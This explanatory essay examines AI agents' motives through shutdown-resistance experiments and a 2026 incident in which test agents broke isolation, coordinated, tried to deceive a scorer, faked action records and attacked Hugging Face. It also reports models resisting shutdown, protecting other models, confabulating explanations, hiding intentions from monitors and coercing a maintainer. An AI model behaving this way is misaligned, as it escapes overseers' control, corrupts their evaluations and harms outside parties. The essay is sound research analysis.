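The two teams disagree less about the motive than these results might suggest. A Palisade researcher has since written that both attribute the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete tasks, and that Palisade never claimed the models had an overall drive to survive. He gave less weight to prompts that bring resistance to zero, because a determined search can probably find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour. A search can also find prompts that produce alarming behaviour, so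 he thought it mattered how hard anyone had looked. Palisade found its first case of resistance on roughly its second attempt, so that case is unlikely to be a lucky find from a long search.

Thorstad points out that the 13-model study used a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the resistance after clear instructions came from Grok 4. These are fair reasons to be cautious about predicting catastrophes. But o3 and GPT-5 also resisted most of the time when nobody had told them what to do, and people who use AI agents can't foresee every conflict between instructions.

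Fortune (2026) reports University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The behaviour could come from imitating how humans protect one another, from a general aversion to harming other agents, or from what the researchers call "AI solidarity". Testing whether the models would protect a person or an ordinary program as readily would help separate these explanations.

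### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those then joined an attack on Hugging Face. Yudkowsky later used the attack as evidence that such agents must be coherent, but coherence alone would not show what they were pursuing.

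OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

The best evidence for this is that the agents already had a way to get the answers. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they believed a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. Many of them couldn't use that flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. Another copy of the answer would have been little help to these agents,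 but information about the scorer might have helped them deceive it.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so submitting the flag would have been enough. An observer who knew the real scoring rule but not what the agents believed might have concluded that they wanted access to other computers for its own sake. As with Alice's poker hand, the same action can be evidence of different goals depending on what the agent believes.

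The timing also supports METR's conclusion. By 10 July, the day before the main attack, most of the agents' messages were about tricking the scorer, and the attack grew out of that work. The investigators had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every apparent reason each had for joining.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
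| Information about the scorer, its code or direct access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents mentioned both the scorer and solutions or earlier attempts, so these counts hardly separate the two motives. When an AI analyst had to choose each agent's main motive, it chose understanding or gaining access to the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. That division is also uncertain, because an agent might have wanted records of earlier attempts to learn how the scorer had treated them. The figures are reasonable evidence that the scorer was the most common concern,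 but the agents' existing access to the correct flags is stronger evidence that they were not simply trying to steal answers.

### What the agents wanted the information for

Understanding the scorer was presumably only a means to some other goal, like the intermediate outcomes that can score highest on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. The obvious final goal is passing the test. A reader commenting on one investigator's essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful for that.

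This explains much of what happened, but some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task and could benefit only the others. They may have cared about the group, but many believed they had already spoiled their own chances and so had little to lose. Other agents also pressed them to take part, and one researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests as instructions. At least one agent agreed to end its run with a very large budget left, whereas another abandoned an experiment because it might endanger its own result. The agents don't all seem to have weighed their own success against the group's in the same way.

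Confusion about the instructions is a much weaker explanation here than in the shutdown experiments. The instructions allowed only the specified flaw, and agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. One agent refused to join, and another dropped a plan to email a real researcher after a fellow agent objected. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and no agent tried to alert a human.

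### Limits of the investigation

The investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words or word fragments long, so they left much of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. This model was behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, and nearly all the rest were instances of an unreleased OpenAI research model. These AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and METR couldn't rule out that the analysts had lied. The investigators didn't have time to check the list of 100 agents' motives in detail.

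The evidence also had limitations. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions or results that agents had faked, though the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI chose the period to investigate and could redact unpublished information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The 100 agents all joined at the busiest time, so their reasons may differ from those of the agents that started the attack.

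The investigators couldn't query the research model, which is the most serious limitation for inferring motives. If they could have repeated the test, they might have truthfully told the agents that only the flag counted. Agents that wanted to pass should then have submitted the flag and left Hugging Face alone, while agents that wanted wider access for its own sake might have continued.

The investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine such questions after incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

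### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Much of the evidence in both cases comes from a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working towards an answer or action. This text can leave out what influenced the model. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that added a hint to a question, where models often changed their answer to match the hint without mentioning it. The paper gives 20% to 30% in one place as the share of cases that mentioned the hint, and in another as the share that didn't. Even if models left out the hint in only 20% to 30% of cases, a chain of thought that doesn't mention a motive would be weak evidence that the model didn't have it.

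Newer models have the same problem. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to ignore the bet that was biasing its estimate. Monitoring can also make written reasoning less informative. Summerfield and colleagues cite evidence that when researchers monitored models' reasoning to prevent cheating, the models learned to leave their intentions out of that reasoning.

A model's later explanations of its behaviour are even less reliable. OpenAI doesn't release o3's full chain of thought, so Schlatter and colleagues asked their models to explain what they had done. One claimed it had been told to override the shutdown, when it had been told the opposite. Others said they had ignored the user's request to allow the shutdown because the developer's instructions took priority. If that were the reason, moving the request into the developer's instructions should have reduced sabotage.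 Sabotage increased instead, so the models had probably made up the explanation afterwards.

Written reasoning is most useful when it suggests an experiment. Gemini's reasoning suggested concern about its unfinished task, and changing the instructions or the timing removed the resistance. The reasoning also revealed a weakness in the test, because a model's response to a shutdown it treats as a puzzle is little evidence of how it would respond to a real one. In 33% of the runs where Gemini didn't comply with the original version, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. With an advance warning, there were fewer failures, but 89% of them included this reasoning.

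Some evidence supports giving the agents' reasoning more weight than usual in the Hugging Face case. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, and METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought. The agents' stated interest in the scorer also matched their days of work on ways to deceive it. Still, the table of motives counts only reasons that the agents expressed. If training had given them a habit of seeking access to other systems, they could have followed it without writing it down as a reason.

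### Lessons from research on apes

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. In one well-known episode, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Nobody had worked out how often an ape that knew many signs would produce such a pair by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace analysed his recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the right signs.

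Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in much of the research on scheming. They argue that it relies too heavily on striking anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, doesn't specify what would count as evidence, and describes results in terms of beliefs and desires that the experiments haven't established.

Shutdown tests are one of their examples. A model told both to answer as many questions as possible and to shut itself down has two incompatible instructions, and will sometimes follow the wrong one. They compare this to a model that is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. If it wavered between the two desserts, nobody would call it a threat to humanity. The experiments with Gemini support this criticism, since clearer instructions eliminated the resistance. The criticism applies less well to Grok 4, which resisted in 67% of runs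 even after Palisade had told it to shut down whether or not it had finished.

They also object to elaborate fictional scenarios that steer a model towards bad behaviour, since a model that behaves badly in one may only be playing a role. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the Hugging Face attack, because it affected a real company and nobody had written a scenario to provoke it. Anthropic (2026) cites another real case, in which a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent then published a personal attack on him. Anthropic says the agent was trying to coerce him into changing his mind, but an agent seeking revenge could have published the same article, so its motive remains uncertain.

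### Whether the motive matters

One reply to the critique is that a system capable of serious harm is dangerous whichever goal best describes it. A robot that disables its off switch to finish a patrol is no easier to stop than one that does so to survive. Hugging Face's private data was equally exposed whether the agents were looking for answers or for information about a scorer.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that capability alone creates some risk, but think the risk is much smaller if the system is fully compliant, because people can tell it what to do. The Hugging Face agents weren't compliant in this sense. They had been told which methods to use, often recognised that they were going beyond them, and carried on. Summerfield and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that high stakes don't justify a lower standard of evidence, since developers can take precautions against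 a behaviour without first agreeing on what motivates it.

The motive still affects which precautions are likely to work. Google DeepMind's researchers see shutdown resistance more as a risk of accidents from unclear instructions than as evidence of a model pursuing its own agenda. If they are right, clearer instructions should prevent much of it, though they don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. If the Hugging Face agents mainly wanted to pass their test, removing impossible tasks and explaining the scoring should make similar attacks less likely. Those changes would do less to restrain agents that valued access to other systems for its own sake, and 66 of the 100 agents in METR's sample had expressed interest in shared infrastructure or credentials.
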